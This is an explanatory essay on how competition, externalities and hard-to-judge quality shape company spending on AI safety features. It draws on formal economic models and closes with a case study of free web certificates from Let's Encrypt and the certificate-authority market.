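# Which AI safety features become commodities and what that means for investment incentives

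## Commodity safety features and the return on investing in them

An AI safety feature is any part of an AI product, or of the work behind it, that makes harm less likely, such as software that blocks abusive text, training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests, or tests for dangerous abilities before a release. Competing companies pay for most of this work, so how much protection the public gets depends a good deal on how much money companies can make from providing it. Some features made money while they were rare but are now included cheaply or for free in nearly every AI product. The economic ideas that explain what happens next to spending on these features mostly predate the AI industry.

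The large cloud providers all offer toxicity filters, which score text for insults, threats and obscenity and block whatever scores too high. A shop that puts a chatbot on its website wants such a filter because an abusive reply would embarrass it in front of its customers, and it has several to choose from. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, also runs classifiers (programs that sort text into allowed and forbidden) to keep its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The shop gets almost nothing from these classifiers, which mostly protect people who are not Anthropic's customers, and the customers may find them a nuisance. After customers complained about refusals, Anthropic released updated models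 that it said would intervene 85% less often on medical or biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This doesn't necessarily mean less protection, since a more accurate classifier also interrupts fewer legitimate questions. But paying customers can complain when a safeguard is too strict, and the strangers it protects have no similar way to object if it becomes too loose.

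The toxicity filter is a commodity feature, meaning that buyers see little difference between suppliers' versions, so suppliers compete on price or include it free. A differentiator is a feature that leads buyers to choose one supplier over another or pay it more. If only one company's model could reliably ignore malicious instructions hidden in web pages, that ability would be a differentiator. If rivals' products come to match it, a differentiator can become a commodity even though the feature itself hasn't changed.

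The weapons classifier has a different economic problem, because most of its benefit is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the sale. In a harmful example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI system helps someone make sexual images of a person without consent, and the victim bears the cost. Externalities are the textbook reason to expect underprovision, which means spending less on a protection than its total benefit to everyone affected would justify. A developer underprovides if it drops a test for weapons-related abilities because the test costs more than it saves the developer, even though it would save the public far more.

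### How a firm decides what to fund

A firm that cares only about profit spends on a safety feature until the last dollar spent brings back only a dollar. That return can come from extra sales, higher prices, avoided losses (refunds, lawsuits, staff hours spent cleaning up) or avoided penalties. Spending more might still prevent harm, but it loses money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) develops a formal version of this argument, in which companies that build on an AI model bear the costs of its failures and will therefore pay the provider more for a safer model.

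This example uses invented figures to show what happens when rivals catch up. A vendor that sells a help-desk chatbot to retailers must decide how many engineers to assign to the filter that catches abusive replies. Each engineer costs $200,000 a year, and each additional one achieves less than the one before. The returns below are in thousands of dollars a year.

| Engineer | Extra sales and higher prices | Avoided losses and penalties | Total while the filter is a differentiator | Total once rivals match it |
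|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 300 | 800 | 300 |
| Second | 300 | 220 | 520 | 220 |
| Third | 150 | 120 | 270 | 120 |
| Fourth | 60 | 60 | 120 | 60 |

While no rival has a comparable filter, the vendor hires three engineers. Each costs $200,000. The third brings in $270,000, but a fourth would bring in only $120,000. Then every rival ships a filter, and the retailers come to see them all as much the same. A better filter no longer wins contracts or supports a higher price. Having no filter would still lose contracts, which alone justifies keeping the first engineer. The avoided losses and penalties also remain, and they cover two engineers but not three, so spending falls by a third. If those other returns had been tiny, spending would have fallen to the minimum needed to claim a filter.

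The losses a company can avoid by investing in safety are limited, though, because it cannot lose more than it owns. It has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount unless an insurer or a regulator gives it one. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole insurance industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies can also leave smaller harms out of their calculations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. For example, a victim who cannot tell which model produced a fabricated image has nobody to sue.

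The sales return can also come from a different product. A content filter is a complement to a language model, meaning that it makes the model more valuable. A cloud company that gives the filter away may recover its cost when nervous customers start paying for the model. A vendor that sells only filters can't recover the cost this way.

Some firms have legal duties beyond profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose. That duty permits spending that profit alone would not justify. However, it does not specify how to weigh these interests, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many engineers Anthropic employs because of it.

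### Low price, low quality and underprovision

The table doesn't show whether letting the third engineer go was bad overall, because it leaves out what the engineer's work was worth to the retailers and their shoppers. Suppose the work spared them $100,000 of harm a year, and the vendor's own $120,000 was real savings. The work was then worth $220,000 and cost $200,000, so the cut was underprovision. If it spared them only $30,000, the work was worth $150,000, which is less than it cost, so the cut was no loss. In that case, the vendor had been paying for the work mainly to take business from rivals.

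Low price, low quality and underprovision are separate problems, though people often confuse them. Software gets cheap for reasons unrelated to its quality. The first copy of a program may cost millions and later copies very little, so pure price competition pushes revenue down towards the cost of one more copy, which for information is about zero (Ross Anderson, *Why Information Security is Hard*, 2001). A free filter may therefore be excellent. An expensive one can still be poor, since Anderson also observed that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from big-name suppliers because nobody gets fired for it.

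Low spending doesn't prove underprovision either. Anderson gives the example of fraud at cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer and was almost impossible to meet, so the banks grew careless. American banks spent less on security than the European ones and suffered much less fraud, because they bore the losses and therefore spent the money more effectively.

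### Why buyers do not pay for security they cannot judge

The retailers in the example treated all filters as the same. A retailer might not pay extra for better filters even if some filters were better. The classic explanation is the economist George Akerlof's argument about used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970).

The owner of a used car knows whether it is sound or a "lemon", but buyers can't tell, so both kinds sell at one price that reflects average quality. Owners of sound cars find that price too low and keep their cars. Average quality drops, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too. Akerlof showed with a small model that this process can end with no trade at all. Suppose quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price *p*, owners offer only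 cars worth *p* or less to them, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. The average car is then worth 1.5 × *p*/2 to a buyer, or three quarters of *p*, so nobody buys at any price at which some owners hold back.

Another point in the same article matters more for safety spending than the collapse does. When buyers judge by the average, a seller who pays to improve quality gets only a small part of the gain, because the improvement raises the reputation of the whole group, including careless sellers.

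Anderson applied the argument to security products. In his example, a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who think the odds are even will offer $2,000, but only the bad cars are for sale at that price, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. He wrote that security engineers complain of the same problem in the markets for the products they use. In AI, two vendors might each advertise a filter that stops 99% of attacks, when one of them spent ten times as much to make the claim true. A buyer who sees two identical claims has no reason to pay for that vendor's higher costs.

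*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this on 330 people. In each of 30 rounds, participants judged skin images, loan applications or hotel reviews, either by themselves or by handing the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right about 90% of the time and bad ones ("lemons") about 15%. Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy score, which was high for the good systems but also for a third of the lemons. With six lemons among the ten systems, choosing one with a high score raised the chance of getting a good system from 40% to about 67%. Showing the score improved decisions enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. Participants who saw no information learned little from experience. They used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common.

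This is decent evidence that a rough public measure can help buyers, but it concerns accuracy, prices were fixed, and there were no real sellers who could game the label. The participants also learned after every round whether they had been right, while buyers of safety features often don't find out. A safety feature is frequently a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after using it. If a company's filter has raised no alarm for a month, there may have been no attack, or the filter may have missed it.

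Sellers may not know how well their products work either. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a blog post, objects to Anderson that the lemons model needs an informed seller, whereas security vendors are as ill-informed as their customers, which makes theirs a market for "silver bullets". The post cites a survey by the research firm Forrester in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. That finding shows that buyers are ignorant, but not whether sellers are. The difference affects which remedy would work. Forcing sellers to disclose what they know helps if they know the truth, but if nobody does, somebody first has to pay for research into measurement. A vendor has little reason to fund that research if its rivals could use the same measurements.

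Akerlof listed several institutions that reduce the lemons problem. A guarantee shifts the risk to the seller, a brand lets disappointed customers punish the seller by avoiding it, and licensing keeps out unqualified sellers. Guarantees and brands work less well for credence goods, because customers who never learn of a failure don't make a claim or switch brands. Licensing is one form of minimum standard, a level of safety or conduct that a law or contract requires of every supplier. A school district imposes a minimum standard if it buys only chatbots that pass a set test for sexual content. But a standard needs a test, and the test can become less reliable depending on who pays for it. Under the US government's old Orange Book scheme for evaluating secure computers, the government ran the evaluations and relied on the results. Under the later Common Criteria, vendors paid commercial laboratories,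 which Anderson argued gave them a motive to choose the most lenient one. He had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations, and none had turned out satisfactorily.

### Safety that sells and the remainder

Better information would not fix everything, because buyers can understand a product's quality and still be unwilling to pay for protection that benefits someone else. Anderson repeats economist Hal Varian's observation that computer users might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own machines, but would hardly pay $1 to stop those machines from being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft.

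Allan Dafoe has offered a way to draw this line for AI. GovAI's *Allan Dafoe* page lists him as its founder and now Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at Google DeepMind. In a discussion of the essay *AI Governance* (2020), Dafoe defended the claim that intense competition pushes developers to cut corners. A critic objected that competition often does the reverse, since people pay more for safe cars and baby products and manufacturers advertise accordingly. Dafoe replied that much of safety is an input to performance, which competition will supply, so he narrowed the term to the part that deserves attention, the safety that doesn't also help a developer win.

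A model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and more useful, so companies will fund reliability without outside pressure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that businesses want, because "Businesses value trust and reliability". Amodei has an obvious interest in safety and commercial value going together, but the claim seems plausible for reliability. It is much less plausible for a classifier that blocks people seeking help with poisoning but occasionally also refuses toxicologists.

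The critic held that competition degrades safety only where outsiders bear the risk. Dafoe accepted that such externalities make matters much worse, but argued that competition can erode safety without them, because a developer in a close race with a rival may rationally accept more danger to itself to keep up. If the critic is right, making developers pay for harm to outsiders would be enough to keep competition from degrading safety, but on Dafoe's view they would still cut some corners.

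The residual also moves. While a toxicity filter wins customers, it counts as performance in Dafoe's sense. Once every rival has one, further improvement to it may slip into the remainder, unless avoided losses or a minimum standard still pay for the work. Whether that happens to a given feature turns on four questions, which one can put to a web certificate as well as to a weapons classifier:

1. Who pays for the feature?
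2. Who benefits from it, and are they the same people?
3. Can buyers verify its quality, before the purchase or at least afterwards?
4. Who keeps funding it when its price falls?

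## What economic models predict about safety spending

The chatbot vendor in the earlier table decided alone how many engineers to put on its filter. But most such vendors rent a language model from a larger company that has already done some safety training, so both companies pay for protection and each can rely on the other's spending. Economists call it crowding out when one party spends less on safety because another spends more. If crowding out is strong, a free safety feature may add little protection, because the customers who receive it stop paying for their own. Several formal models predict how strong crowding out will be, but their predictions differ.

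### One provider and many competing firms

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy of INSAIT, a research institute at Sofia University, studies one provider that sells access to a language model to *m* competing firms. The running example is a group of travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot sometimes gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency loses reputation or is fined. The provider bears none of the losses from accidents and invests in safety only to earn a higher fee.

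The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm separately over the fee. Next, each firm decides how much safety training to add with its own data. Finally, the firms compete for customers by choosing how much to sell. At every step, each party maximises its profit, taking the earlier steps as given.

More safety data make accidents rarer, but each extra batch helps less than the one before. A firm's cost per unit sold, leaving out the provider's fee, is

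a + b/(effective safety data)^β

Here *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the extra cost of accidents when nobody has added safety data, and *β* sets how fast that extra cost shrinks as data accumulate. Effective safety data equal *k* + *n*^*ρ*, where *k* is the number of units the firm collects and *n* is the provider's total. The untrained model counts as one unit of *n*, so the provider pays for *n* − 1. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data because they fit the firm's task less well. With *ρ* = 1/2, 16 units of the provider's data are worth four of the firm's.

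A firm keeps adding data until the next unit would cost more than it saves, which leads to this rule:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The star marks the firm's best choice. *λ* is what the firm pays for a unit of data, and *A* measures how much profit it loses when its cost per sale goes up. k_m is the total protection the firm wants, whoever supplies it. The firm wants more protection when accidents are expensive and less when data is expensive. If the provider supplies less than k_m, the firm makes up the difference; otherwise, it adds nothing.

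Up to k_m, then, crowding out is complete, with each firm cutting its own effective protection by one unit for every unit the provider adds. A free feature makes a customer safer only if it provides more protection than the customer would have bought anyway.

### A worked example

Suppose eight firms each pay the provider a flat subscription. Let *β* = 1, *bA*/*λ* = 100 and *ρ* = 1/2, and let a unit of data cost 1 for both the provider and the firms. The provider's bargaining power, *φ*, is also 1/2, so it gets half of any gain it divides with a firm.

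With these numbers, k_m is the square root of 100, so each firm wants 10 units of protection. At that level, one more unit would save the firm about 1, which is what the unit costs.

The provider stops at *n* = 4, which is worth 2 units to each firm. One more unit of its data would save each firm about 0.25, or about 2 across all eight firms. The provider would recover half of that in fees, just enough to cover its cost of 1. The industry as a whole would gain about 1 from that extra unit. Given how the firms respond, industry profit is highest at *n* = 16.

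| | Provider's data | Worth to each firm | Each firm adds | Protection | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider chooses | 4 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 67 |
| Best for industry profit | 16 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 63 |
| Firms must reach 5 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 67 |
| Firms must reach 15 | 4 | 2 | 13 | 15 | 107 |

The provider spends 3 units on safety when 15 would be best. The firms make up the whole difference in safety, but at a higher price, so the provider's underinvestment wastes 4 units of money without reducing safety. Someone who looked only at the provider's accounts might therefore underestimate how well the public is protected.

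The eight firms would be willing to pay the extra 12 between them, since it would save them 16. But each bargains alone, after the provider has spent its money, so the provider can count on only half of the saving. Charging by the amount of text processed leaves even less for the provider to capture, because the fee raises the cost of every sale. If the firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), the provider would choose about 2.7 instead of 4.

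Competition among the firms, by contrast, raises safety spending. A firm with lower accident costs can sell more, but the industry as a whole gains nothing from sales that one firm takes from another. At the same similarity of 0.5, industry profit would be highest if every firm held about 5.5 units of protection instead of 10. Including consumers' gains from cheaper products raises the best level to about 9.9. Firms that spend more on safety than the level that maximizes industry profit may therefore still be spending about the right amount.

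### When the provider's shortfall does lower safety

The comforting result depends on firms topping up. They won't if the provider's best level, discounted for relevance, already exceeds k_m. This happens when the provider has many customers, because a single batch of its data protects all of them.

Suppose the customers are 64 dental practices in different towns, which barely compete with one another, and k_m is still 10. The provider chooses *n* of about 137, which gives each practice 11.7 units of protection. The practices add nothing, since each already has more protection than it would pay for. Industry profit would be highest with *n* at about 217, or 14.7 units each. With these numbers, the provider's shortfall starts to reduce safety once it has more than 20 such customers. A toxicity filter that a cloud company builds once for thousands of small shops is probably closer to the dental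 example than to the one with eight firms.

An appendix covers the case where firms can switch to a cheaper alternative, either a rival provider or an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Either option strengthens the firms' bargaining position, so fees fall, but by an amount that does not depend on *n*. The provider therefore still collects the same share of each further improvement and does as much safety training as before.

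This is the model's most hopeful result for commodity features, but it is fragile. It requires some cost to switching providers, since otherwise competition drives their earnings to zero and they leave the market. It also assumes that firms keep buying from the provider. If the dentists actually moved to an untrained open-weight model, they would lose the shared training and drop from 11.7 units to the 10 they would pay for themselves.

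### Standards, fines and subsidies

In the eight-firm example, a law requiring every finished chatbot to reach 5 units changes nothing, because the firms already choose 10. If the law requires 15, the provider stays at 4 and each firm adds 13. No firm would have done this voluntarily, because going from 10 to 15 means spending 5 more to reduce its accident losses by about 3.3, from 10 to 6.7. Firms that were saving little money by using the model may stop using it.

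The regulator could instead set the standard for the provider. Requiring *n* = 16 lowers total cost to 63 but leaves protection at 10, because each firm cuts back to 6. The provider loses 4 and the firms together gain 8. Raising protection to 15 through the provider alone would take 225 units of its data and cost more than twice as much as the standard on the firms.

Subsidizing the provider would cause the same crowding out. If a subsidy halved its data costs, the provider would choose 16, but the firms would cut back and protection would remain at 10. Subsidizing the firms would raise protection, because they supply the last unit. Fines would also raise it. If fines made accidents four times as costly, each firm would want 20 units instead of 10.

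Shifting existing liability from the firms to the provider only raises the fee, since the provider passes the cost on. New liability raises safety spending when training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly makes the business less profitable, and spending may fall.

### Limits of the model

Tsoy analyzes only everyday errors that become steadily rarer as training data accumulate, not catastrophic risk, so the analysis fits a toxicity filter much better than a weapons classifier. k_m also excludes harm to outsiders that doesn't lead to fines or lost customers for the firm.

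The results on minimum standards assume perfect enforcement, which is a strong assumption for a credence good. A regulator would have to measure whether a chatbot has reached 15 and punish every shortfall. If nobody can measure safety, the standard might lead developers to get certificates for 15 without making their chatbots safer.

The firms in the main model are also identical. In an appendix version where they differ, the provider behaves in much the same way, although some firms may be topping up while others have stopped.

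The main measure of welfare adds up profits and what consumers gain from their purchases, but it omits the harm that accidents do to consumers. When another appendix includes that harm, the best level of safety spending often rises. It can also fall, because better training lowers costs, so firms sell more, and more use brings more of the accidents that training cannot prevent.

### Why a weak standard might reduce safety

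*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) also models a company that builds a general-purpose system (the generalist) and another that adapts it to a particular use (the specialist). In this model, a legal minimum for safety that the market already meets can make the product less safe.

The two companies share revenue, which rises linearly with the product's safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. In the numerical example, which splits revenue evenly, the generalist and the specialist each add 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. After safety costs, each has 0.1875 left.

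If a law requires the specialist to deliver safety of at least 0.4 and the generalist invests nothing, the specialist has to supply all 0.4 or sell nothing. The generalist then collects half the revenue, 0.2, at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it earns by investing. So it stops investing, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The specialist's return on safety drops to 0.04, but it stays in business. A requirement of 0.3 would have no effect, because the generalist would collect only 0.15 by investing nothing.

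Laufer and colleagues proved that if costs are squared in this way, and both companies would invest in performance as well as safety without regulation, then some weak standard always backfires. They also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies bargained over how to split the revenue, and found cases of backfiring under all three bargaining rules they tried.

Standards for both companies work much better in the model. If the law requires 0.3 from the generalist and 0.6 from the finished product, each company has 0.21 left instead of 0.1875, and the product is safer too. Each company was already willing to do more if the other did, but neither could trust the other's promise until the law made it credible.

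The two models differ mainly in how the downstream company responds when the upstream company does less. In Tsoy's model, each extra unit of safety costs the same but brings less benefit than the last, so the downstream company has a target and fills any gap below it. The upstream company can't exploit a legal minimum set below that target. In the simplest version of the other model, which Laufer and colleagues set out in an earlier draft, each unit brings the same benefit but costs more than the last. The downstream company therefore adds the same amount of safety however much the upstream company has done. It fills a gap only when a law forces it to, and the upstream company can exploit that.

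Tsoy attributes the difference to the squared costs, the lack of downstream competition, and the lack of bargaining over fees. The squared costs seem to matter more than bargaining itself, since the simulated bargaining didn't remove the effect. It also matters what the parties divide. Tsoy's provider takes a portion of what remains after a firm has paid for its own safety work, so leaving more work to the firm shrinks the fee. The generalist takes a portion of revenue, before the specialist's costs are deducted.

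Neither work tests its assumption on real companies. A retailer that keeps adjusting its filter until complaints stop is aiming for a target level of safety. A medical software company whose three safety engineers do what they can with each model they receive is closer to adding a fixed amount of safety. For companies of the second kind, a regulator should be wary of setting a legal minimum slightly below current practice, because in this model the dangerous range for a minimum is just below the level of safety the market already provides.

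### When several parties share the same protection

Some protections are shared by many parties, any of whom could pay for them, rather than passed down a chain from provider to customer. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three cases, in which safety depends on everyone's total effort, the weakest party's effort or the strongest party's effort.

Suppose eight companies rely on one public set of tests for finding flaws in chatbots, and the tests' reliability depends on the companies' total effort. Suppose also that each company loses 100 if the tests fail, a unit of effort costs 1, and *x* units of effort give the tests an *x*/(1 + *x*) chance of working. A company on its own would spend 9, for a 90% chance. Eight companies would also spend 9 in total, because no company gains from adding a tenth unit. The total that minimizes the eight companies' combined losses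 and spending is about 27, for a chance above 96%. As more companies joined, this best total would rise, but actual spending would stay at 9.

When the companies differ, the one with the most to gain relative to its costs pays for everything and the rest free ride. Crowding out is one for one, as in Tsoy's model. The same happens when only the strongest party's effort counts, for instance when any one laboratory's discovery of a flaw protects everybody.

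In the weakest-party case, by contrast, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of safety for everyone. If eight AI agents hold the same password, an attacker needs only one of them to leak it, so extra care by the other seven is wasted. Identical parties can reach the best level without help, but they can also get stuck at a lower one because nobody benefits from being the only careful party. Adding more parties of mixed quality makes the system less reliable because it raises the chance of including a very careless one. It also makes a very motivated party more likely, which helps where total effort counts.

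The remedy depends on whether safety is determined by total effort or by the weakest party. When total effort matters, Varian shows that a fine works if it falls on the party that can prevent failure most cheaply and equals the other parties' losses. When the weakest party matters, making one party compensate the other in full removes the other's reason to be careful, and its carelessness then causes the system to fail. A standard of due care avoids this because a party owes compensation only if it falls short of the standard. This is a separate argument for minimum standards, and it applies even when no provider is shirking.

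Free riding can get worse when parties act in turn. When safety depends on their total effort, the first party may do nothing because it knows the second will then have to contribute. Total effort is never higher than it would be if both chose at once, and it is sometimes lower. The company that trains an AI model nearly always acts before the companies that build on it.

### Racing to release

A developer that spends another month on tests pays its testers for that month and releases its product later. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it also risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. The models above do not include these effects of delay.

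*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose between releasing a product now and first spending a period on internal tests, which catch an unsafe product only some of the time. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its rival follows later. This advantage can lead both firms to release early even though they would earn more in total by waiting. Such a race is more likely when the two products share the same risks, because a head start is worth most if both products turn out safe and compete. There can also be too little early release if internal tests are poor, because each firm may wait for the other's release to show whether the technology is dangerous.

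In this model, a firm should pay for only part of the total harm because it receives only part of the benefit. If consumers gain 3 for every 1 of profit, the firm receives a quarter of the benefit and should pay for a quarter of the harm. Charging it for all the harm would make it too cautious. The right liability corrects what the firms would choose jointly, but it doesn't remove the head start, so they may still race.

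*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources can make the race safer when there are few firms, but less safe when there are many. Firms in the model also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since common rules would let them all slow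 down.

Governments may not always need to make rivals hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which rivals do so voluntarily when the shared risk of disaster is high enough, although this is harder to sustain if they can hide their progress from one another.

### Predictions the cases can test

If crowding out works as in Tsoy's model, customers who get a feature free will stop paying for their own version, and protection will improve only for those who had been buying less than the free version provides. If customers instead kept up their old spending and added the free feature on top, that would count against the model.

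Varian's total-effort case predicts that funding for a shared component stays close to what its single most motivated user would pay, no matter how many others depend on it. Funding that grew in proportion to the number of users would contradict this prediction.

A legal minimum below current practice should leave safety spending unchanged, or reduce it if providers can shift safety work to their customers. A minimum above current practice should raise spending and may drive some firms out of the market.

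Where an early release wins customers who stay, developers are likely to cut slow pre-release testing before they cut filters that they can add later. The models support this prediction less directly than the others, because neither Choi and colleagues nor Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues distinguish between the two kinds of work.

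## Website encryption: free certificates and underfunded code

An encrypted website needs encryption software and a certificate, which lets browsers confirm that they have reached the right site. Aas, Barnes and colleagues report in *Let's Encrypt* (2019) that a basic certificate from one of the five largest sellers cost an average of $178 a year in 2015. Later that year, a nonprofit began giving certificates away, and it has since found enough money to serve hundreds of millions of sites. OpenSSL, the encryption software that much of the web relied on, had always been free, and in 2014 it had one full-time developer.

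### What a certificate does

Suppose a woman in a café opens her bank's website. Whoever runs the café's wireless network could send her a copy of the site and collect her password. Encryption alone wouldn't protect her, because she could have a perfectly encrypted conversation with the impostor. Her browser also has to know that the encryption key it is using belongs to the bank. This takes four steps:

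1. The bank creates a pair of linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret.
2. It applies to a certificate authority, an organization that vouches for websites, which checks that the applicant controls the bank's web address.
3. The authority signs a small file, the certificate, that ties the address to the bank's public key.
4. When the woman visits, the bank's server sends her browser the certificate. The browser checks the signature against a built-in list of trusted authorities and shows a warning if it finds no match.

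Apple, Google and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, each keep a slightly different list of trusted certificate authorities, as the software magazine Increment explains. A bank chooses the authority and pays for the certificate. Its customers rely on the certificate, usually without knowing which authority the bank chose.

### What buyers paid for

In the early 2010s, several hundred organizations could issue certificates that browsers trusted, but about three quarters of the certificates in use came from Symantec, GoDaddy and Comodo. Browsers treated all basic certificates alike, but this did not lead to a price war. In 2013, Symantec's GeoTrust brand charged $149 and had a much larger market share than Gandi, which charged $16.

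The higher price bought little extra security, because any trusted authority could issue a certificate for any address. A bank that used the most careful authority was still exposed if a thief could get a certificate in the bank's name from the most careless one. This is Varian's weakest-party case, with hundreds of authorities as the parties. Buyers also had no good way to tell how careful an authority was.

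Large companies had other reasons to pay more, but careful issuing was not among them. Sellers bundled certificates with malware scans and tools for managing thousands of certificates. Choosing a famous brand was easier to defend to shareholders or regulators if something went wrong. Browser makers were also less likely to remove a big authority. In March 2013, a single GoDaddy authority had signed 26% of all valid certificates, so rejecting it would have set off warnings across a quarter of the encrypted web.

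In July 2011, an intruder who reportedly sympathized with Iran's government broke into DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, and issued 531 false certificates for addresses including those of Google, Facebook and the CIA. Investigators found that DigiNotar had missed 30 critical software updates and had no antivirus protection, although it had passed its regular audits. The European Union's cybersecurity agency wrote that the attack had exposed the communications of millions of people, and that some experts believed it had put the lives of Iranian activists at risk. Few of the people affected were probably DigiNotar's customers.

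After DigiNotar was breached, browser makers stopped trusting it, and it quickly went bankrupt. With a budget of a few million dollars a year, it could not have paid for the damage, and its parent company, Vasco, was unharmed. Comodo and Verisign, which were much larger, also had breaches but suffered no similar consequences.

### How certificates became free

Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority run by the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), opened to the public in December 2015. Two groups had been working separately on automated certificate authorities, one at Mozilla and the other at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organization, before they joined forces in 2013.

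Let's Encrypt replaced buying a certificate with an exchange between two computers. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt sends back a random value. The program puts that value in a file at a set location on the site. Let's Encrypt then fetches the file, and a matching value shows that the program controls the site. The certificate lasts 90 days, and the program requests a new one before it expires. Under the old system, administrators often needed more than an hour to install a certificate, and about 20% of certificates lapsed before their owners renewed them.

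Aas and colleagues argue that automation and the zero price depended on each other. Paying staff to check millions of applications would have made it too expensive to give certificates away, and charging for each certificate would have made it hard for hosting companies to turn on encryption for all their customers at once. About 200 hosting companies built Let's Encrypt into their services, and one of them had nearly 34 million sites with Let's Encrypt certificates.

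ISRG spent about $3.0 million in 2018, not counting donated services, or about two cents for each of the 155 million website names its certificates covered in January 2019. The number of websites it served grew from 492 million to 762 million over the latest year covered by ISRG's annual report (2025). By January 2026, 60.7% of all websites used Let's Encrypt, according to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let's Encrypt for websites* (2026).

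The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over an encrypted connection also rose, from 27% in 2013 to 78% in 2023 (Hoffman-Andrews, 2023, *Celebrating Ten Years of Encrypting the Web with Let's Encrypt*). TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 98.6% of requests from people were encrypted in mid-2026 on the network of Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for site owners. That figure excludes sites that don't use Cloudflare.

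Let's Encrypt was only one reason website encryption spread. Most traffic goes to a small number of popular sites, which mainly used other certificate authorities, and in early 2019 only 3.6% of connections from users of Firefox's test version relied on a Let's Encrypt certificate. Large internet companies had also sped up their own adoption of encryption after Edward Snowden revealed mass government surveillance in 2013. The free certificates helped small sites most, many of which had never had a certificate.

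Of 94,000 consistently popular sites that had adopted Let's Encrypt by 2019, 75% had previously used another authority's certificate, while across the web as a whole, most adopters were new to encryption. This roughly fits Tsoy's prediction that a free feature adds protection only for customers who had been buying less.

The old sellers did not cut their list prices. The average for the same five companies was about $185 in mid-2019, slightly more than before Let's Encrypt opened. Customers who kept paying presumably wanted the support, the management tools or the brand.

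### When browsers stopped displaying the premium version

Authorities also sold "extended validation" certificates, for which they checked a company's legal identity as well as its control of a web address. Browsers marked sites that had these certificates, for example with a green address bar. In 2013, Verisign charged about $1,000 for one and had 63% of this market, while GoDaddy charged $100 and had 5%.

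Researchers found that users did not notice or understand the display, and Chrome, Firefox and Safari decided to drop it. The premium certificate then looked the same to visitors as a free one. Stack Overflow, one of the world's 40 most popular websites, switched to Let's Encrypt in July 2019. But earlier that year, more than 83% of the top 100 sites still used either extended validation or a version with lighter identity checks. These figures are too early to show how far demand fell after browsers dropped the display.

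The public probably lost little protection. Browsers accepted both basic and extended certificates for a bank's address, so a thief who could get a basic one didn't need to pass the stricter checks. The sellers had charged for a feature that set extended certificates apart only while browser makers chose to display it.

### How browser makers police issuers

Aas and colleagues acknowledge that Let's Encrypt had only an indirect effect on how securely other certificate authorities operated. Free certificates did not stop a careless authority from issuing a false one. Browser makers could put pressure on careless authorities, because an authority they no longer trust has almost nothing to sell.

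Google requires every certificate authority on Chrome's list to bring users more value than risk. In 2025, it announced that Chrome would stop trusting two authorities by default, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, after losing confidence in their reliability, according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*. Such removals are easier than in DigiNotar's time because public logs now timestamp new certificates. Chrome can reject those issued after a certain date and keep accepting older ones, which Google Chrome's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* describes as a way to minimize disruption for existing customers. An authority's size therefore protects it less from removal, although its customers must still find another supplier.

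Large sellers comply with these rules. To meet a Chrome requirement, DigiCert is reorganizing the keys it uses to sign certificates. The industry has also agreed to cap the life of publicly trusted certificates at 47 days by 2029, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen one.

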